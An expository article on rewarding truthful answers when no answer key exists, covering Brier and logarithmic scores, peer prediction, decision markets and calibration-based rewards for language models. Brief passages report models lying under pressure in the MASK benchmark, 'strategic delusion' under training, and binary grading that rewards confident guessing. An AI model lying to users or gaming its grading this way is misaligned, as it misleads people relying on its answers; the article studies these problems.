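# Rewarding truthful answers to questions that cannot be checked

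## Truthful answers and questions that never resolve

Polling firms pay survey respondents, forecasting tournaments give prizes to accurate forecasters, and AI developers train language models by scoring what the models write. An organiser who has an answer key can reward correct answers more than wrong ones. Researchers call the correct answer, known independently of what the respondents say, the ground truth, and a question resolves when an event or finding settles it. Many questions never resolve, or resolve too late for organisers to base rewards on the result. For about two decades, economists and computer scientists have studied how to reward answers to such questions, under the name "information elicitation without verification".

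Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, treats the survey case as a hiring problem. The organiser wants information that only the respondent has, and she can give a false answer as easily as a true one. With a flat fee, she loses nothing by answering truthfully but gains nothing from the effort of thinking hard. A reward for truthfulness is a payment rule under which she expects to earn most by working out what she believes and reporting it. Lehmann assumes that she cares only about the payment. A reward designed on that assumption may fail with a policy adviser who also wants a particular law to pass.

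When a language model is trained with rewards, a program, a person or a second model scores its answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the score measures. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contrasts training on clicks, which favours a false headline whenever it attracts more readers, with training on human judgements of whether a text is true. Human judgements track truth more closely than clicks do, but only as long as the person can tell whether the text is true. At the extreme, the paper compares the human judge to a hunter-gatherer who has to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

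### True answers and sincere answers

A true answer fits the facts, and a sincere answer states what the respondent believes. An answer can be one without the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each case. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it, but the enemy has none, so his statement is sincere and false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", guards ask Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tries to mislead the guards by saying that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, which makes the answer insincere and true. If respondents were paid for matching an answer key, Ibbieta would be paid in full and George would get nothing.

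Evans and colleagues use a set of implications to distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A system is honest if it believes whatever it states, undeluded if whatever it believes is true, and truthful if whatever it states is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods. A system that believes nothing and never speaks meets all three definitions, so a useful reward must also give credit for answering.

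Accuracy and honesty can also diverge in language models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 models on factual propositions such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They asked each model about the proposition several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the model in a situation with a reason to lie, and counted a lie whenever its answer under pressure contradicted that belief. Among the ten models for which they list a rate, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy (whether beliefs matched the facts) and −0.60 with honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with scores of 86.46% for accuracy and 68.99%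 for honesty. These models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates will be out of date.

The honesty measure in these tests compares a model's statement with its belief, so in principle it needs no ground truth. Ren and colleagues nevertheless left out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, which are the ones at issue here. The measure also counts a model as honest if it gives the same falsehood in both settings. Evans and colleagues worry that training could encourage this. If a model earns reward for a false statement and loses reward for dishonesty, it can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Unlike a survey payment, which mostly affects what a person says, training can also change what the model believes.

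### Six kinds of question without an answer key

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the number of people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years as an example of a question that will eventually have an answer, but not within the lifetime of anyone now forecasting it. Rewarding truthful answers can be difficult even for short-range questions. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks an expert how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her once the quarter is over. She does best to report zero, since the firm will not pay her if it goes bankrupt. Lehmann sees the same difficulty in forecasts of global catastrophe.

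Causal questions, such as whether a mask mandate reduced deaths from COVID-19, stay open for a different reason. The statistics cover deaths under the policy the government chose, and nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred under the policy it rejected. Karger and colleagues warn against replacing the causal question with two ordinary forecasts, one of deaths if the government imposes a mandate and one of deaths if it does not, and reading the difference as the effect. Governments may be most likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad, so a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives can, without contradiction, predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

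Other questions could be answered now, but finding the answer would cost more than anyone will pay. For example, testing every resident of a city would show what share of them carries a certain infection today. *Collective Revelation* uses disease prevalence as its example of a quantity that is valuable to know and hard to measure objectively. Self-reports can raise the same problem. Whether a participant in a drug trial drank alcohol at home is a fact, but usually only the participant observed it. Cost is a less absolute obstacle than the others, because an organiser who can check even a few randomly chosen answers has an answer key for those few.

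People with the same evidence can still disagree about some questions, such as whether a social media post is misinformation. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) counts content moderation among its unverifiable cases. Two moderators can read the same post and background sources and reach opposite verdicts, and another source may not help if they disagree about how to weigh the ones they have.

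Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, classes answers to evaluative questions such as "Is this hotel good?" as subjective data. Guests apply different criteria, no single ground truth exists, and the organiser wants to learn the spread of opinion. A guest can still answer sincerely or insincerely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, include the insightfulness of an explanation among the topics that resist objective scoring. Fact and taste are much harder to separate there than with hotels. Whether moral and political questions have true answers is a separate dispute.

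Finally, a question may have no determinate answer. *Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026) begins with "The first sentence in this essay is a lie." Is that sentence true? If it is, it is a lie, and lies are untrue. If it is untrue, the authors have asserted an untruth as people do when they want to be believed, which makes it a lie, and so the sentence is true.

Real questions often combine several of these difficulties. Whether a reform lowered unemployment is a causal question, and economists may also disagree about it after reading the same studies. What a reward could achieve depends on the kind of difficulty. Pandemic deaths and infection rates are facts, so a reward can succeed or fail in drawing out the truth about them, even if nobody can tell which. For the hotel question, a sincere answer may be the most a reward can draw out. *An Information Theoretic Framework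 For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) covers both situations with one phrase, truth that is "hard to access or even does not exist". But Faltings notes that some of the proposed rewards assume a ground truth behind the reports, so they do not carry over to subjective questions.

### Signals, priors and equilibria

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a labour reform caused a fall in unemployment. It appoints a panel of economists and questions each one separately. Each economist has seen private evidence, such as a survey of firms in one region. Game theorists call this evidence a signal, and here it is either "yes" or "no". Each signal is right with probability 0.8, whether or not the reform caused the fall. Before seeing any evidence, all the economists put the probability that the reform caused the fall at 10%.

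That shared starting point, called the common prior, is a strong assumption. The panellists agree on the 10% and on the reliability of everyone's signals, and all of them know that they agree. As Srinivasan and colleagues recount, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. If moderators tell each other exactly what they think of a post and still differ, either they started from different priors or they do not reason as the theory requires.

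The ministry cannot observe the truth, so its payments can depend only on the panel's reports and on what it knows about the panel's priors and signals. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, include this restriction in their definition of the problem. The restriction makes the survey a game, because each economist's payment depends on what the others report. A strategy is a rule that assigns a report to each possible signal, such as "report my signal" or "always report 'no'". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each panellist, in which nobody can expect to earn more by changing only her own.

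An equilibrium can have nothing to do with the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if all three submit the same number. Zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick web search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three submit 500 million, none of them gains by switching, but the same is true if all three submit zero. An equilibrium is uninformative if reports do not depend on anyone's signal, and truthful if everyone answers sincerely.

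A reward is incentive compatible if sincere answers form an equilibrium. Even a flat fee meets this definition, because nobody gains by lying when every answer pays the same. Theorists therefore usually want a strict equilibrium, in which any insincere answer lowers the respondent's expected pay. Waggoner and Chen proved that no payment rule provides this for every possible panel. The designer must know something about how the panellists' priors and signals are related, or limit the rule to panels of a certain type.

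### The labour reform in numbers

With a prior of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 reforms like this one would have caused a fall in unemployment and 900 would not. For one panellist and one randomly chosen colleague, we assume that their signals are independent given whether the reform caused a fall.

| | Reform caused the fall | Reform did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her signal is "yes" | 80 | 180 | 260 |
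| …and her colleague's is "yes" | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Her signal is "no" | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| …and her colleague's is "yes" | 16 | 144 | 160 |

After a "yes" signal she is in one of 260 cases, and in 80 of them the reform worked. She therefore believes "yes" with probability 80/260, or 0.31. Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

She expects her colleague's signal to be "yes" with probability 100/260, or 0.38. After a "no" signal, her belief in "yes" drops to 20/740, about 0.03, and she expects her colleague's signal to be "yes" with probability 160/740, or 0.22.

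If a panellist has a "yes" signal, her sincere report depends on what the ministry asks. If it asks for her signal, she should report "yes". If it asks for the probability that the reform caused the fall, she should report 0.31. If it asks whether the reform caused the fall, she should answer "no", because she still thinks it probably didn't. Below, panellists report their signals unless the text specifies a probability.

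Suppose the ministry now pays each panellist for matching a colleague's report. If the colleague reports sincerely, a panellist with a "yes" signal wins with probability 0.38 by reporting "yes" and 0.62 by reporting "no". She does better by reporting "no", so paying for plain agreement is not incentive compatible here. Faltings describes the same temptation for a passenger whose flight with a well-regarded airline was eight hours late. He expects other passengers to praise the airline, so he praises it too. The panellist can still learn something about her colleague's signal from her own, because a "yes" raises the chance of a matching "yes" from 0.22 to 0.38. How to interpret this increase depends on the independence assumption. If both economists had relied on the same flawed survey, their signals would agree far more often, for reasons unrelated to the reform.

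There are four views on what an organiser should do with such questions. The most cautious is to reward only answers that somebody can check, for example with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports her real probability. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed a second approach, called peer prediction, which uses other respondents' reports in place of the correct answer and scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's. A third, developed around language models, is to reward answers that a human or machine judge approves, or that are consistent with the model's other answers. Sceptics argue that no scheme can reward truth on these questions, because every substitute for the correct answer rewards something else.

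## The case for rewarding only what can be checked

On the most cautious of these four views, a reward can track the truth only if the truth appears in the formula for the payment. The model is weather forecasting, where the outcome is soon known. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that scoring systems can tempt forecasters to "hedge", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do. He proposed a score for probabilities that gives forecasters no reason to hedge, and his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau tried it on forecasts of rain over six-hour periods. Some criticised it at first, which Brier put down partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disappointment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

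### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier penalty for a forecast on a yes-or-no question is (p − x)², where p is the reported probability of "yes" and x is 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it turns out to be "no". A forecast of 0.8 for rain receives a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Brier added a second, equal term for "no rain", so his penalties are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In his example of ten real forecasts, the average penalty on his scale was 0.19. It rained three times, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

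Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The reward is 0 if that probability was 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define what the two scores have in common. Suppose the forecaster really believes "yes" with probability q. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives her a better expected score than q does, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one. For the Brier penalty, she expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Multiplying out gives

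q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report. Since (p − q)² is zero if she reports q and positive otherwise, she does best only by reporting honestly.

The proof for the logarithmic score uses the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. If she reports p instead of q, her expected score changes by

q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + ((1 − p) − (1 − q)) = 0

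so she can only lose by moving away from q.

Other scores look just as reasonable but are improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn about the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They also point out that a proper score generally becomes improper when meteorologists rescale it into a "skill score", which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would bring.

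Suppose that the ministry will one day learn for certain whether its labour reform caused the fall in unemployment. A panellist with a "yes" signal believes that it did with probability 0.31. She can compare her possible reports:

| Her report | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
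| 0 | 0.308 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.256 | −0.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.31 | 0.213 | −0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.692 | −∞ | 0.31 |

She does best to report 0.31 under both proper scores but 0 under the linear score, even though she thinks there is almost a one-in-three chance that the reform worked.

A proper score also rewards effort. A panellist who never looks at her evidence can report only the prior of 10%, and expects a Brier penalty of 0.090. If she looks, her forecast will become either 31% or 3%, and her expected penalty, averaged over the two cases, falls to 0.075. More generally, Gneiting and Raftery prove that a score is proper exactly when an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of her belief. Convexity means that looking at evidence can never lower her score on average. In 1956 McCarthy first characterised proper scores for questions with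 finitely many answers, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

The proofs hold for every belief q, so the organiser does not have to know the forecaster's prior or how reliable her evidence is. They also need only one forecaster, so there is no one for her to coordinate with and no uninformative equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen's result rules out an equally general guarantee without an answer key. The proofs do assume that the forecaster cares only about her expected score and understands how the rule works, which may not be true of real people.

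Outcomes also expose mistakes. A sincere forecaster with bad information scores poorly once the answers are known, and after enough questions the organiser can tell whom to trust.

### Where the proof breaks without an outcome

The ministry will never learn x. The panellist's belief q enters the proof at only one step, when she calculates her expected penalty by weighting the two possible values of x by how likely she thinks they are. If the formula does not include x, q does not enter the proof.

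The ministry could use something else for x. If it assumes that reforms do nothing until proven otherwise, it sets x to 0, the penalty becomes p², and every panellist does best to report 0 whatever she believes. If it uses a colleague's report as x, the algebra is unchanged, except that q is now the probability that the colleague reports "yes". If the colleague reports sincerely, a panellist with a "yes" signal should then report 0.38 instead of 0.31, and one with a "no" signal should report 0.22 instead of 0.03. The score is still proper, but she now does best to report her belief about her colleague. If the ministry used a judge's verdict as x, she would do best to report her belief about the judge.

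If the entire panel reports "yes", the reform may have worked, or it may have failed and everybody relied on the same flawed survey. Any payment that depends only on the reports is identical in the two cases, whereas a Brier penalty would be low if the reform worked and high if it failed. Defenders of peer prediction can reply that the payment may still make sincere reports the best choice, provided the organiser knows enough about how the panellists' signals are related. But if the organiser is wrong about that relationship, there will never be an outcome that shows the mistake. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) similarly concludes that prediction markets that settle on their participants' own forecasts need a common prior to elicit truthful forecasts.

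### Waiting, proxies and spot checks

If the answer will eventually be known, the organiser can collect forecasts now and pay later. Delay shrinks every possible payment by the same proportion, so an honest report is still the best one, but the incentive to give it is weaker. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $377 today. The organiser also has to act on the forecasts long before learning which forecasters were good.

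A more serious problem arises if the chance of payment depends on the answer, as in Lehmann's bankruptcy example. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, and thinks she is only half as likely to collect her reward if the catastrophe happens. If the reward is one minus the Brier penalty, her best report is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.05

or about half of what she believes.

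Instead of waiting, the organiser can score forecasts of something that will be known sooner. The ministry might promise to score its panel against an official evaluation due in two years. Each panellist would then report the probability that the evaluation finds an effect. If the evaluators reach the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the reform worked, a panellist who believes 0.31 should report

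0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35

The ministry can convert this back to 0.31 if it knows the evaluators' error rate and the panellists assume the same rate. But if some panellists suspect that the evaluators want to please the minister, their forecasts will mix a view about the reform with a view about the evaluators, and the ministry can't use the score to separate the two.

Random checks help when checking is possible but expensive. In the drug trial, a clinic could ask all participants whether they had been drinking, then give a blood test to a random one in twenty. It would pay those it tests twenty times the normal score and pay the others nothing. Each participant's expected payment is the same as if everyone were tested, so participants still do best on average by answering truthfully. The clinic runs 95% fewer tests, but the payments are much more uneven.

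The multiplier grows as checks become rarer, and no multiplier works if the chance of checking is zero. If respondents can tell which questions nobody will check, they can answer those however they like without affecting their pay. An organiser might hope that habits formed on checkable questions carry over to the rest, or might combine a few spot checks with scores based on colleagues' reports, but the theory of proper scores does not guarantee that either approach works.

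### Forecasts that influence a decision

Organisers often want forecasts to help them choose between several options, but only the chosen option will produce an outcome. Robin Hanson's decision markets address this case. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he dates his first posting of the idea to 25 April 1996. In an ordinary prediction market, participants revise a shared probability and earn money for moving it closer to the outcome. In a decision market, the organiser runs a separate market for each option, takes the option with the best forecast, and cancels the markets for the others.

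Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how an expert could exploit this. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets currently give developer A 60% and developer B 80%, and the expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she had nothing to correct about B. But if she pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The market for B is then void, and she is rewarded for improving the forecast for A. With a Brier score, she expects to gain (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 by lying.

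The expert in this example has no personal interest in who gets the job, so only the payment rule gives her a reason to mislead the manager. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a theorem by Othman and Sandholm that in certain kinds of decision market, a neutral, fully informed trader may profit by causing a worse decision. It describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem in general. Forecasts can also affect the outcome more directly, for example when voters react to a published election forecast.

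Chen and colleagues' remedy is to make the decision by lottery. The forecasts can set the odds, but every option must have some chance of being drawn, and the organiser divides the score for the chosen option by that chance. If A has a 5% chance of getting the job, the expert's score on A is multiplied by 20 when the manager hires A. On average, her scores on A and B each count once. She cannot gain by shifting the odds, because they cancel out of her expected payment.

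They also prove that this kind of guarantee requires a lottery. Suppose one option has no chance of selection, and two experts disagree only about that option. The experts then agree about everything that can happen. Whichever of them expects the lower payment could submit the other's forecast and expect to earn at least as much, so honesty is not strictly best for at least one of them.

The drawback is that the manager must sometimes hire the developer with the worse forecast. Making this rarer increases the possible payments. If A has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, the organiser has to multiply the score on A by a thousand, and as the chance approaches zero, the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit. A government that used this method to decide on a mask mandate would have to be willing to leave people unprotected because of a random draw, even if every forecaster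 favoured the mandate.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having the experts forecast a proxy instead, so that the organiser can choose the option with the best forecast. The result is then only as good as the proxy. Chen and colleagues also assume that the experts do not care which option wins. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who do care, such as Lehmann's adviser who wants a law to pass.

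A lottery comes too late for the labour reform, which is already in force. The ministry could choose the regions for its next reform by lottery and score forecasts for regions with and without it. A fair draw would also solve the problem that Karger and colleagues found in forecasts about mask mandates, since the severity of an epidemic cannot influence the draw. The ministry would learn the average effect of such reforms, but not whether the original reform caused the fall in unemployment.

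### Scoring language models against an answer key

When developers train a model on mathematics or factual questions, they usually have an answer key, and the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading teaches models to guess, because "I don't know" always earns 0 while even a wild guess has some chance of earning 1. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

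They also examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore score higher on those nine than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure.

In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, right-or-wrong grading is a zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. A panellist who gives "yes" a probability of 0.31 answers "no", and so does one who gives it 0.03. Both get the same mark, so neither has a reason to reveal how sure she is.

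Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability c then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. With a threshold of 0.75, it costs 3, and the panellist who is 69% sure of "no" would expect to lose 0.23 points by answering. She should say that she does not know. Kalai and colleagues derive this from the scoring formula and do not train a model on it.

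Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did train models with a different reward. Their model gives an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is correct, minus a Brier penalty on the confidence. If an answer is right with probability a, the expected reward works out as

a² − (c − a)²

The model does best by stating its real chance of being right, and by choosing the answer for which that chance is highest.

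Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes this loophole for the Brier penalty but not for the logarithmic one. Under the logarithmic version, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a score with bounded penalties.

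They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They trained one version with the usual right-or-wrong reward and another with the added Brier term. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They also tested the models on six datasets not used in training.

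| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier term roughly halved the error. Results were similar for training on 15,000 mathematics problems, where calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy stayed almost the same.

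The model with the Brier term also wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the model with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model with the Brier term to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, still far below the other model's, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

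An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and Damani and colleagues report that their model sometimes assigned high confidence to two contradictory answers. Their evidence comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

The same reward can work for forecasting questions that have since resolved, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates in a particular month. The developer has to choose events that happened after the model's training text ends, because otherwise the model may remember the answer. A single outcome can also favor a worse forecast. If an event with a 31% chance does not happen, an honest forecast of 0.31 incurs a penalty of 0.096, while an overconfident forecast of 0 incurs none. Honest forecasts score better only on average over many questions, so the developer needs many resolved questions. Questions about the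 next hundred years, or about what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected, cannot be used because there is no outcome to score the forecasts against.

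## The case for scoring people against each other

Supporters of the second view accept that the organiser will never observe the truth, so they base each person's payment on another person's report instead. The simplest version, which Waggoner and Chen call output agreement, pays two people whenever their answers match. Their main example is the ESP Game, in which two players who cannot communicate type words describing the same image and score points once both have typed the same word. The game has collected labels for more than 100 million images.

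Paying for agreement fails when one answer would come as a surprise. On the economists' panel, it rewarded a panellist with a "yes" signal for reporting "no", because the prior was 10%. With a prior anywhere between 20% and 80%, a "yes" signal would have made "yes" the likelier report from a colleague too, and paying for agreement would have worked.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement elicits the answer that fits the players' common knowledge. Two players who see a dog can safely type "dog". A player who recognises the breed has no reason to type "otterhound" unless she expects her partner to recognise it too. For labelling photographs, "dog" is good enough. The panellists' common knowledge consists of the 10% prior and the reliability of their signals. The answer that fits this knowledge is "no", which the ministry could have worked out without a panel.

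### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues also compare two people's reports, but they do not pay for a match. In their peer prediction method, each panellist reports her signal, and the ministry uses Bayes' rule to turn that report into a forecast of what one colleague, the reference respondent, will report. It then scores the forecast against the colleague's actual report with a proper scoring rule.

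In the labour reform example, the ministry turns a "yes" report into a forecast that the colleague will say "yes" with probability 0.385, and a "no" report into a forecast of 0.216. With the logarithmic score, the panellist receives:

| Her report | Ministry's forecast of a "yes" from her colleague | Her score if the colleague reports "yes" | Her score if the colleague reports "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
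| "Yes" | 0.385 | −0.96 | −0.49 |
| "No" | 0.216 | −1.53 | −0.24 |

If she has a "yes" signal and her colleague is sincere, her expected score for a sincere report is

0.385 × (−0.96) + 0.615 × (−0.49) ≈ −0.67

and for a false one

0.385 × (−1.53) + 0.615 × (−0.24) ≈ −0.74

If her signal is "no", she expects to score −0.52 by being sincere and −0.59 by lying. Being sincere is best whichever signal she gets, even though her colleague is always more likely to report "no". The forecast already accounts for how common "no" is, so she gains nothing by joining the majority. She doesn't have to do these calculations, but she has to trust the ministry to do them correctly.

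Sincerity is an equilibrium, meaning that no panellist gains by being the only one to lie. Let g(s) be the probability that a sincere colleague reports "yes", given that a panellist's own signal is s. If her colleague is sincere, g(s) is her belief about the colleague's report. The ministry scores the forecast g(s) if she reports s, and g(t) if she reports some other signal t. Under a strictly proper rule, she gets her best expected score only when the forecast equals her belief, so lying lowers her expected score whenever g(t) differs from g(s). The same argument applies to every panellist.

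The argument assumes that her colleague is sincere. If the colleague always says "no", she does better by saying "no" too, so the method also has an uninformative equilibrium, which sceptics emphasise.

### What the ministry has to know

The common prior matters because the forecast the ministry computes has to match the one the panellist would make herself, though small differences do no harm. Under the payments in the table, she does better to report "yes" whenever she thinks the probability of her colleague saying "yes" is above about 0.30. Suppose she agrees with the ministry about the reliability of the signals but has a prior of 20% instead of the ministry's 10%. She then expects a "yes" from her colleague with probability 0.50 after a "yes" signal and 0.24 after a "no" signal, so she still reports sincerely. A panellist with a prior of 50% expects a "yes" with probability 0.32 even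 after a "no" signal, so she will always report "yes", while one with a prior of 2% will always report "no".

Miller and colleagues suggest letting respondents state their priors as well. A respondent wants the ministry to make the best possible forecast on her behalf, so she has a reason to state her prior honestly. She should state it before she sees the evidence, because afterwards she may unconsciously adjust it. She also has to report it separately from her signal, because the ministry could not tell from her final forecast alone how much of it came from the evidence.

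If many people have rated similar things before, the organiser can estimate the necessary figures from their reports. The organiser doesn't need an answer key, because the figures describe how often two people's reports match, not how often they are right. However, the past reports must have been sincere.

A respondent may also know something about her colleague that the organiser does not. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on an interdisciplinary review panel who knows enough computer science to guess how the computer scientists will rate a proposal. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion, she may distort it to better predict their ratings. Miller and colleagues recommend asking each reviewer for a separate rating from the perspective of each discipline.

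The proof also requires different signals to lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and point out that it fails only by coincidence. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that when it fails, no payment rule can help, even if the organiser knows everything about the panel's priors and signals. If two signals lead a respondent to the same beliefs about everyone else, any given report has the same expected payment after either signal, so a report that is best after one is also best after the other.

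Forecasts that nearly coincide are a bigger practical problem. If each economist's signal were right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.8, the two forecasts would be 0.462 and 0.458. A panellist with a "yes" signal would lose less than 0.00003 points by lying, compared with 0.07 in the original example. Answering truthfully would still be a strict equilibrium, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in score.

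The method can also pay for effort, but this is expensive. A panellist who never looks at her evidence does best by always saying "no", which earns an average score of −0.578, while one who looks and reports sincerely averages −0.560. If looking costs her the equivalent of $50, the ministry must multiply all scores by about 2,650 for the difference to cover that cost. Her pay will then vary by up to $3,400 depending on one colleague's answer.

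Multiplying the scores or adding a fixed amount doesn't change the incentive to be sincere, so the ministry can make sure that nobody owes it money. Miller et al. also suggest scoring each respondent against several colleagues and averaging the results, which reduces the role of luck. For people who dislike risk, they suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

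### Asking many similar questions

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), an organiser who does not know how respondents' signals are related can either ask the respondents themselves, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or ask everyone many similar questions.

Suppose the ministry has dozens of labour reforms to assess, and the panellists cannot tell them apart before seeing the evidence. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed the first reward for this situation. In its simplest form, the ministry gives a panellist 1 point if she and a colleague give the same answer about the same reform, and takes away 1 point if her answer about a second reform matches the colleague's answer about a third. Evidence about one reform is uninformative about another, so a match across two reforms reflects only how often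 each person says "yes" or "no". Deducting a point for such a match removes the advantage of always giving the popular answer.

Two sincere panellists agree about the same reform in 680 cases out of 1,000: both say "yes" in 100 and both say "no" in 580. Across different reforms, they agree with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or 0.615. The expected payment is the difference between the two rates:

| What the two panellists do | Agreement on the same reform | Agreement across different reforms | Expected payment |
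| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are sincere | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Both always say "no" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is sincere, the other always says "no" | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| One is sincere, the other tosses a coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| One is sincere, the other reports the opposite of her signal | 0.320 | 0.385 | −0.065 |

A panellist with a "yes" signal now has a reason to reveal it. A "yes" report matches her colleague's answer about the same reform with probability 0.385 and an answer about another reform with probability only 0.26, so she gains 0.125 on average. A "no" report would match her colleague's answer more often, with probability 0.615, but it would match an answer about another reform with probability 0.74, so she would lose 0.125 on average. The ministry doesn't need to know the prior, because the answers about other reforms show how common each answer is.

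Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the reward for crowd workers, who must spend effort to form a judgement and will skip it if nobody pays them for it. Someone who answers without looking at the question expects to earn nothing, whatever pattern of answers she chooses. The reward works only for yes-or-no questions, and it depends on everyone's signals being right at least half the time. If a colleague's evidence were usually misleading, a sincere panellist would lose money for disagreeing with it. Two panellists who both report the opposite of their signals also earn 0.065, a loophole that sceptics have pursued.

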